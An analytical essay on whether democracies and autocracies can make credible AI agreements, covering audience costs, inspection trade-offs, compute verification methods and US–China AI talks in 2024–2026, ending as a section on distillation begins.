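An autocracy with weak checks at home can look for checks abroad. Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2018), in *Cooperative Autocracies*, studied bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise not to seize or unfairly tax property owned by each other's investors. An investor who suspects a breach can take the government to an international tribunal. Autocracies sign these treaties more readily than democracies and seem to comply with them better. Up to 2010, the average autocracy had faced less than one claim and the average democracy almost three. Mexico had faced 19 and Canada 15, while Qatar and Belarus had faced none.

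Arias and colleagues explain this by treating the treaties as a substitute for institutions at home. In their model, a government promises to tax an investor at a rate no higher than p. If it charges a higher rate t, the country's own institutions make it repay the difference with probability π. The investor's expected tax rate is then πp + (1 − π)t. In the illustration that follows, p is 10 per cent, t is 50 per cent, and a treaty is assumed to raise π to 0.95 in either kind of state.

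| State | π without a treaty | Expected tax without a treaty | Expected tax with a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.9 | 14% | 12% |
| Autocracy | 0.2 | 42% | 12% |

The treaty makes the autocracy far more attractive to investors but changes little for the democracy, which they already trusted. The autocrat gets the investment without building independent courts that might also limit the regime. In the data, signing a treaty improved credit ratings and bond prices only for autocracies. It also helped leaders stay in office, and helped autocrats more than democratic leaders.

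The counts of claims are weaker evidence of good behaviour than they look. Many claims are frivolous, and the averages don't adjust for how much foreign investment each state has. Investors may also avoid the governments they trust least, which would reduce the number of claims against those governments.

Even if autocracies keep investment treaties, they may not accept equally strict treaties on other subjects. Ginsburg, in *Authoritarian International Law?*, finds that authoritarian governments tend to favour looser cooperation, negotiated settlements and rules that help the regime survive. Investment treaties are strict, but they bring in money that autocrats can use to reward supporters. An AI agreement might not bring in such money. It would also have no obvious equivalent of the investor, who notices a breach quickly and has a financial reason to complain.

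### Is the mixed pair the hard case?

If some autocracies can make believable promises, a democracy and an autocracy need not cooperate less readily than any other pair. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, nevertheless used a game-theoretic model to predict that two democracies or two autocracies would cooperate more readily than one of each. She found evidence consistent with this in the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, a record of events between states from 1948 to 1978.

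Audience costs account for part of this pattern. Suppose two states in the prisoner's dilemma both publicly promise restraint. A democratic leader who breaks the promise loses 3, an autocrat who breaks it loses 0.5, and each state does what is best for its leader. Without promises, both states would race and get 1 each.

| Pair | What they do after promising | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | Both hold back | 3 and 3 |
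| A democracy and an autocracy | The democracy holds back, the autocracy races | 0 and 4.5 |
| Two autocracies | Both race | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When a democracy makes an agreement with an autocracy, its ability to bind itself becomes a weakness, because it must keep its promise even while the autocracy races to develop AI. A democratic leader who foresees this will not sign. Voters might forgive a leader who responds to a rival's breach by racing too, and a treaty could explicitly allow this, but the democracy would have to discover the breach in time.

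The example doesn't explain why two autocracies would cooperate well. Leeds's model also includes the ability to withstand a failed policy and the ability to adjust when circumstances change. An autocrat who can drop an agreement overnight loses little by trying one with an unreliable partner. If both sides can do this, each can respond to a breach at once, which may be enough to deter it. A democracy that needs months to repeal a law is at a disadvantage with a partner that can leave overnight.

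Later research partly supports the idea that states prefer partners with similar political systems. Bochtler (2021), in *Authoritarian Member States of the UN*, examined which states had jointly sponsored 14,995 draft resolutions in the UN General Assembly. Democracies tended to sponsor resolutions with other democracies. Autocracies jointly sponsored fewer resolutions overall, but they also preferred to do so with other autocracies, particularly on human rights. Joint sponsorship shows that governments want the same text, but it is weak evidence of whether they would keep a promise that was hard to keep.

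*Autocracies and International Cooperation*, by Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014), is one of the few studies focused on how autocracies work with others. Haggard and Cottiero (2021) cite it as evidence that authoritarian regimes act collectively. That fits Leeds's result for pairs of autocracies, but it doesn't show that autocracies find democracies harder to deal with. *Dictators don't necessarily favour cooperation with other authoritarian regimes over democracies* (Kuntz and Odinius, 2015) suggests that autocrats choose partners pragmatically, much as leading democracies do.

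In World Trade Organization talks, shared interests mattered more than similar institutions. Tarlea and Weiler (2025), in *What Drives International Cooperation?*, analysed 1,567 documents that members submitted between 2000 and 2012. They counted two countries as cooperating when they made a joint statement or registered support for each other. Democracies cooperated more than other states only with countries they traded heavily with, including autocracies. Tarlea and Weiler attribute this to exporters, who lobby for agreement and have more access to democratic governments. The type of autocracy made little difference, unlike in Weeks's study of threats.

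The link between democracy and membership of international organisations also varies by period. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*, Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues (2025) traced which states belonged to these organisations from 1816 to 2023. They describe an earlier study of 1965 to 2000 in which a move from autocracy to democracy raised the predicted number of memberships by 20 per cent. Democracies joined more organisations over the full two centuries, but within shorter periods the link appeared mainly in the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s, and it was generally absent after 2000. The data concern individual states rather than pairs, but they are a reason not to assume that Leeds's result from the Cold War still holds.

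Another problem with comparing mixed pairs to pairs of democracies is that it partly compares rivals with friends. Goldfien (2025) notes in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that democracies almost never have hostile security relationships with one another, and that in most international rivalries at least one leader faces no real electoral check. The United States and China might distrust each other's promises about AI even if both held free elections, because each fears what the other would do with a lead.

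On this evidence, a democracy and an autocracy probably find it harder to cooperate than two democracies do. It is less certain that they also find it harder than two autocracies do, and strong common interests can outweigh the difference.

### When unlike leaders suit each other

Goldfien describes a situation where the difference between systems can even help. Leaders who want to make peace with a rival must be willing to negotiate and able to win support at home. Hawks, who favour confrontation, are less willing to negotiate, but voters trust them when they do. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their leaders, so they can't easily tell whether a deal is wise, but if a hawk supports it, they can infer that the case for it is good. Doves, who favour compromise, are keener to negotiate but less convincing, because voters suspect they would have wanted a deal anyway.

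An autocrat has less need to convince the public. Regime insiders may be able to punish the autocrat, but they usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves. A dovish autocrat can therefore pursue peace, while a hawkish democratic leader can persuade voters to accept it. Goldfien finds this combination in Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War, and in Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat in the late 1970s. Gorbachev and Sadat valued partners who could win over their own publics, and Reagan and Begin valued partners who sincerely wanted a deal.

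Both cases succeeded, so they show how such a pairing can work but not how often it does. They are also about reaching an agreement rather than keeping it for decades. If the argument holds for AI, an American president known for opposing limits on the technology could win support for a deal with China more easily than one known for caution, but it would be hard to get such a president to want a deal.

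### Three ways a promise can fail

A country's promise can fail because a new government drops it, a legislature never approves it, or the leader who made it changes course. Democracies are more prone to some of these failures than autocracies, and recent AI policy has examples of all three.

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the US government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, and three days later signed a new order to remove barriers to AI development. Audience costs did not prevent this, because the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Trump would have disappointed his own supporters by keeping it. Voters may punish a leader who breaks a promise, but those who voted against the promise have no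 reason to make a successor keep it.

A change of government can also repair trust. McGillivray and Smith (2000) noticed that cooperation often resumes when a new leader takes office after a dispute. Other states seem to direct their punishment at the leader rather than the country. In a democracy, voters can end the punishment by replacing the leader, which gives the leader a reason to behave well. Removing an autocrat may take an uprising, so the population may live with the punishment for years.

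Failure to ratify is mainly a problem with democracies. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, alongside the European Union and the United Kingdom. A state doesn't have to carry out the convention until it ratifies it, and the Biden administration left office four months later without doing so. The other parties can at least see this kind of failure, because they know who has ratified. A difficult approval process also makes a promise more credible, as Martin argued about linked bargains. An autocrat can usually get approval quickly, but a partner learns less from that approval.

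The classic argument associates the third failure, a leader who is free to reverse course, with autocracies. Beijing began and ended its purge of technology companies under Xi, without an election. But American policy on AI chips changed just as freely, because a democratic leader has much of an autocrat's freedom where the law leaves a matter to the president. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Congress did not vote on any of these decisions.

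China may learn more about how reliable an American promise is from its legal form than from the fact that the United States is a democracy. An executive order takes effect quickly but lasts only as long as a president wants it to. A treaty or a law is harder to get and to abandon. The AI companies' White House accord is not a treaty or a law.

### Why AI may be different

None of these studies examined agreements on AI, and evidence from trade and war may not carry over. Most obviously, a tariff or a troop movement is hard to hide, whereas a company or government may be able to hide the training of a model from the voters or party officials who might punish the breach.

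Retaliation may also come too late. A country that breaks a trade treaty by raising tariffs gains a little each month until its partners respond, after which the old terms can return. But a country that breaks an AI agreement by secretly building a much more capable system might gain an advantage that its rivals can't reverse. A leader who expected this might accept a heavy political penalty at home for breaking the agreement, or expect the public to approve once the country had won.

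The statistical results are also averages over many states, while an agreement on frontier AI would depend heavily on the United States and China. These two are larger and compete more intensely than most mixed pairs, so the averages are a poor guide to how they would behave. An AI agreement would also mostly regulate what private companies do, whereas governments themselves set tariffs and send troops.

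Finally, audience costs help only if the audience wants the leader to keep the promise. Weeks assumed that people dislike a leader backing down because it harms their country's reputation or suggests incompetence. On AI, a leader may have made conflicting promises. The Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". A president who has promised victory could face more backlash at home for slowing down than for breaking an agreement with China, and Chinese leaders who have promised technological strength to their own public could face the same problem.

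## Why is compliance hard to check between open and closed societies?

Compliance is hard to check because the access inspectors need to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also help its rivals attack or outcompete it. A closed society reveals little without inspections, but it also has more secrets for inspectors to find. In AI, however, the more open society does not always reveal more, since American companies keep their most advanced models private while Chinese companies publish many of theirs.

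### Why an honest state may refuse inspection

Arms control is rare, although states spent about 2.2 per cent of the world's output on their militaries in 2016 and rivals could save money by holding back together. A state could prove to its rivals that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse because inspectors can learn more than whether the state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

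In the model, state B might arm in secret and state A wants to prevent it. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they dispute or takes costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in weapons. If the investment succeeds, B can demand a larger share. If it fails, A may still notice the attempt, especially if B is open.

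A deal has to meet two conditions. The first is that B must not gain by cheating under the eyes of the monitors:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished by A. The left-hand side is what B risks. S is the most A could offer B for keeping the deal, beyond what B would get if punished. B loses this reward if it arms successfully, because A then sees the new weapons. B also loses it if the attempt fails and A detects it, which A does with probability τ. The discount factor δ is the value of a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now.

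The second condition, which protects B, is that monitoring must not expose B so badly that A would rather attack than keep the deal. Formally, the total the two have to share must be at least what A could get by attacking an exposed B plus what B could get by shutting the monitors out and arming.

The numbers in this example are new, but the conditions come from Coe and Vaynman. States A and B share benefits worth 10. A conflict now would give A 6 and B 2 and destroy the other 2, while a newly armed B would get 8 from a conflict. Trying to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 per period and has a 20 per cent chance of success, and δ is 0.9. Without B's cooperation, A detects 10 per cent of failed attempts. Each increase of 10 percentage points in detection shifts some of the value of a conflict from B to A.

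| Shift for each 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 48% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 63% | 40% | No |

The more inspections shift power toward A, the more A demands for itself and the less it has to offer B, so a deal requires better detection. If inspections reveal no sensitive information, some level of monitoring always makes a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But a deal may be impossible when inspections reveal a lot, even if B has no wish to cheat.

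### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites like these. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime.

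Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Their claim is hard to test, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam for much of the period. But the recordings are good evidence that a closed regime may refuse inspection for reasons unrelated to cheating, and that outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is cheating.

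Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and if France found out, it might stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Inspections can therefore threaten open societies too, including those with a free press and elections, as Britain had.

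The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but in 1972 they agreed to limit long-range missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) instead attributes it to the missiles' move into underground silos, after which they no longer looked like space exploration rockets.

The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators later settled on narrower access, in which a sensor at a missile factory could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

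Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of military spending over two centuries. But they chose the cases for their variety and did not test how often the trade-off decides the outcome across all possible agreements.

### What an AI inspector would see

Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies to find out which ones states manage to control. They asked how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Civilian nuclear programmes look much like the early stages of weapons programmes, but they are isolated from most other activities. Inspectors therefore learn little about the rest of a country's forces, which helps explain why so many states accept inspection.

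Arms control is least likely to work for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors have to look closely to detect a violation, and doing so reveals too much about the inspected state. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" and place cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology in it. The only agreement they found for such technologies, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. They expect AI to be in the dead zone too, and suggest limiting what states do with it rather than what they possess. Under such limits, other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

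Their forecast for AI is mainly about military uses, and it goes beyond their data, which cover weapons and delivery vehicles but exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons. An agreement on frontier models could target the hardware companies train them on, which is easier to find than software. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is an industrial installation that needs power, cooling and a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers and intelligence agencies, and an observer cannot tell which from the outside.

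Checking what a cluster does requires a closer look, and each step exposes something else.

| What the inspector examines | What it would help to prove | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | That there are no undeclared clusters | Military targets; how much computing power a state can mobilise |
| A data centre's power use and network traffic | That the chips are doing the declared work | The timing of experiments; bottlenecks; which sites do secret work |
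| The code and data of a training run | That the run stays within agreed limits | Methods that competitors could copy |
| A company's internal models | That they have passed the required tests | Model weights that a spy could steal; unannounced abilities |

Disclosing the locations of facilities may be tolerable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. Information about how companies use their chips is far more sensitive, because it includes the models themselves.

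Even reports that look harmless can reveal sensitive information. Daley warns that a rival could combine summaries of chip use with satellite images and hiring data to work out a laboratory's schedule. It could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman argues that a monitored state therefore needs proof of what a monitoring tool can and cannot collect. That proof may require the other side to disclose how its tools work.

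### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most technical methods needed years of research. They suggest that more access can often make up for missing technology. Between rivals, this creates a trade-off between verification and secrecy, because the methods that are ready now expose the most. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as usable today, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous.

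Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. The three technical methods are security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people and are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The human methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until research on them has advanced considerably.

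Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could do so after five years of serious effort. In one of their schemes, hardware in a data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what data the chips handled without revealing it. The owner later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Programs there check whether the data match the string and comply with the rules, and only the result leaves the building. The owner could then prove compliance without revealing most of the secrets it would have to reveal today.

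Small trials of compliance checks have begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm amodo describes its pilot system for recomputation, which repeats declared work to see whether the results match. The pilot runs on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results. Checks for a real agreement would have to cover many thousands of chips and withstand attacks by a major state. Daley writes that it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring can protect secrets under those conditions.

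### What an open society reveals without a treaty

Coe and Vaynman contrast an open state, where newspapers report on military affairs and civilian firms own the relevant sites, with a closed one, where the government controls the press and the army runs the sites. Inspections are riskier for the closed state because they reveal more that outsiders did not already know. The closed state is also harder to monitor from a distance, so its rivals need inspections more.

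In the earlier example, A could detect only 10 per cent of B's failed attempts without B's help. If B were an open society, journalists, lawsuits and leaks might raise this to 50 per cent. That is above the 43 per cent needed, so A could accept B's promise without sending inspectors. If B were closed and inspections revealed a lot, no deal would be possible. When an agreement binds both sides, each must be able to accept the other's promise, so the closed side alone could prevent an agreement between an open and a closed society.

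The open side may also resent the imbalance. During the Cold War, American officials believed their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, so they pressed for inspections, which Moscow resisted. Coe and Vaynman predict that two open adversaries should reach arms control agreements more often than two less open ones. They leave testing this to future research, and it may be hard to do because serious rivals are seldom both democracies.

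Much information about American AI companies becomes public against their will. Documents that a US court unsealed in 2025 showed Meta employees discussing the use of pirated books to train models. In 2024, journalists and former employees revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Listed companies must also tell investors about their finances and major risks. Nvidia, for example, reports its data-centre sales every quarter.

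Disclosures from lawsuits, company accounts and employees would help a foreign government monitor an AI agreement, but they are an unreliable substitute for inspection. Lawsuits take years and are unlikely to concern a secret training run. Accounts show how much a company spends on computing but seldom what it uses the chips for. An employee may notice a violation sooner, but a company could limit how many people know about it.

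### Is the openness one-sided?

Chinese companies are often more open than American ones about the models themselves. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training method and hardware from its 2023 technical report. In its 2024 report on V3, DeepSeek described the model's design in detail and stated that training had used 2,048 Nvidia chips for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek also published the model's weights.

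The most advanced American models may stay inside a company for months. This matters for pacing because a hidden lead can make restraint unstable, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Baker and colleagues point out that tests of public products would not reveal models that a company uses only internally. Foreign governments get little access to these models. According to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

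China has reason to distrust American companies, and assurances from Washington may not help much if the US government can't see inside those companies either. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations by their own companies, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity. That rule suits a government that supervises its companies closely, because one that doesn't might look complicit when it simply didn't know about a violation.

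China is hard to monitor even when its companies publish papers and weights. DeepSeek's figures leave out the cost of earlier research and experiments, and readers of the report cannot independently confirm them. Published weights let outsiders examine one model, but not learn whether the company, or the Chinese military, has secretly trained a more powerful one. For monitoring an agreement, papers that a company chooses to publish are less valuable than court orders and leaks, which can expose what it wanted to hide. The United States has more of this second kind of openness.

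### Can verification work without trust?

The difference between open and closed societies would matter less if verification worked equally well on any state. Harack and colleagues aim to design such verification by assuming that states will cheat whenever they can get away with it and will use AI for their most secret work. Under their design, a monitor would rely on mathematics and jointly inspected hardware rather than on a free press.

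Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, describe chips with security processors that rivals could trust without trusting each other. Each bloc would make its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. If one bloc tried to use a hidden weakness in its own processor, the other processor would block it. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart at random. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices, and a 95 per cent chance with 3,000. These figures assume the test always recognises an altered device and the inspectors can choose freely from all the devices made.

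So far this approach exists mainly as designs, laboratory research and small pilots. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. But it does not address undeclared chips, which a closed society could hide more easily. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. That makes a free press less important, if the factories cooperate and inspectors can account for the chips already in use.

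Until the technical methods mature, an agreement would have to rely heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and these methods depend most on how open a society is. An engineer in California can report a violation to a journalist or a court, while an engineer in China would risk far more by reporting one, and foreign governments might never hear of it. Baker and colleagues propose protections against state retaliation, but nobody has tested them in an AI agreement between rivals. For the next few years, regime type is likely to matter more than one would expect from the technical designs.

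Even a good technical system would leave some doubt, and how much doubt a government accepts would depend partly on its political system. A US president who needs the Senate's approval has to persuade critics who can point to every remaining way to cheat, while a Chinese leader faces less public pressure. Daley describes how this can become a cycle in which fear of espionage limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access.

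The superpowers faced this problem in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and neither figure came from a technical calculation. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only ones that would have required inspectors.

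## Do differing political values rule out agreement?

Differing political values don't rule out agreement, but they limit what an agreement can cover and make vague wording more dangerous. The American and Soviet governments disagreed about property, religion and elections, but they signed the 1963 test ban because it suited them both. On AI, the United States and China have reached several limited agreements since 2024, while democracies have fallen out over texts meant to express values they share.

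### How values get in the way

Governments can want different outcomes because their values differ. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under the American AI plan of July 2025, a government testing centre is to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. A chatbot that follows the Chinese rules closely would tend to do badly in the American test. Each government understands what the other wants and rejects it, so better drafting can't resolve the disagreement.

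Governments can also use one word for different things. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A Chinese standard from February 2024 lists 31 *anquan* risks for chatbot developers, starting with content that violates core socialist values. A month later, the United States proposed a UN General Assembly resolution that links "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to human rights. China co-sponsored it, and it was adopted without a vote. Both governments have therefore endorsed safe AI, but a model that criticises the Communist Party may count as unsafe in China and not in the United States.

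Finally, a government may reject a reasonable proposal because it distrusts the motives behind it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. The American plan warns that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Each government suspects that the other has hidden motives for calling for common rules.

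These problems have different remedies. Governments that want different outcomes can leave a subject out or trade concessions on it. If they disagree about what a word means, they can define it. If they distrust each other's motives, they need either evidence, such as an offer that would put a government at a disadvantage if it didn't mean it, or verification, which makes motives matter less.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

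Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official AI talks. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, apparently for different reasons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted to manage specific security risks.

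This affected who attended. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) suggests a smaller mismatch, since it lists China's science ministry and internet regulator among the participants. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

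In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in much the same words. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which looks ahead to the 2026 talks, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The statement did not define human control. An officer who has five minutes to approve a strike that a machine recommends formally makes the decision, but the machine may have determined it. The statement also did not cover the warning systems that tell leaders whether an attack is under way, and it provided no way to check compliance. The United States probably gave up nothing by agreeing, because its policy had required a human "in the loop" since 2022.

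The Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington. China and the United States then went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was developing.

### Washington, September 2026

President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. The two teams, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, first discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*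 (2026), differ mainly in what they call the technology.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel even though they use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's government kept writing "AI". 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked about this, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China respected the American wording, but the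 spokesperson did not adopt it.

Other gaps in the wording matter more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

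In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that China and the United States can't coordinate while they define "major risk" differently. It says they should agree on what each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one fails to do so.

A disagreement over what a word means can lead to distrust. Suppose China and the United States have agreed to report serious AI failures, and ten failures occur in Chinese laboratories in a year. Both governments consider six of them serious. China also counts a seventh, and the United States counts two others. China honestly reports its seven. If American intelligence learns of the other three, Washington will see that China did not report two of the eight failures that Washington considers serious. It may conclude that China hides a quarter of its serious failures, although China has kept the agreement as it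 understood it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment "firmly in command". He added that the United States and China should have "no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

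The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target during an operation ordered by a general would break the first, broader rule but not the second. Being "involved" may also require less than the "control" that the Lima statement called for.

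The Chinese account is even vaguer. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry said that Xi had called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The ministry also said that Trump had called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism. The military pledge therefore rests on an American official's word, whereas both governments put the Lima statement in writing.

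It is also unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. In October, China's foreign ministry declined to say when the talks would be held. On 24 November, five days after the leaders' meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for that month and did not say it had been held. The leaders' conversation may have replaced it, or officials may have met without publicity.

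### A democracy against global rules

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed international AI rules and Xi was more open to them, roughly the reverse of what one might expect from the leaders of a democracy and an autocracy. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. In the White House press pool's version, quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he opposed "any form of robust regulation", which would include strict national rules as well. Xi called for joint work on safety, and in July he had called for shared rules and technical standards.

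Political values alone can't explain the American position, since the United States was as much a democracy under Biden, whose government proposed the UN resolution. One possible reading of China's position, among several, is that its government is sincerely worried about AI. It already makes companies assess chatbots before offering them to the public, and Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo in 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks. Singer, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ThePrint that Chinese officials had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Even a Chinese government that cared only about its own security would have reason to ask, since a dangerous American model could harm China too.

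Others read the same appeals as an attempt to slow the United States. Strict rules on the most advanced models would mostly affect American companies, and China gives up almost nothing by calling for cooperation. But a government that mainly wanted to slow America down should have welcomed Amodei's appeal for a slowdown, and Beijing called it fearmongering. At APEC, Xi also urged other countries to adopt AI more widely. Beijing's rejection of Amodei's plan isn't conclusive, because the plan would eventually have asked China for restraint too, but it suggests that Beijing wants help with accidents and access to technology more than a limit on the speed of AI development.

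China may also want influence. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson says the UN should have the central role in governing AI. The UN gives every country a voice, including many that have good relations with China and no leading AI company.

A government can have all these motives at once. Each country's stance also fits its place in the race, because the leader has more to lose from common rules and a country in second place gains a say in them. Incentives seem to explain the two positions in Shenzhen better than political values do.

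Motives still affect how long an agreement would last. If China supports safety cooperation because it is behind, it may lose interest once it catches up, but if it fears accidents, its interest should grow as its own models improve. Either motive could lead it to make public appeals for cooperation. A report from Beijing of a dangerous failure in a leading Chinese model would be good evidence of sincere concern, because it would embarrass the government and help a competitor.

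### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The technique is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

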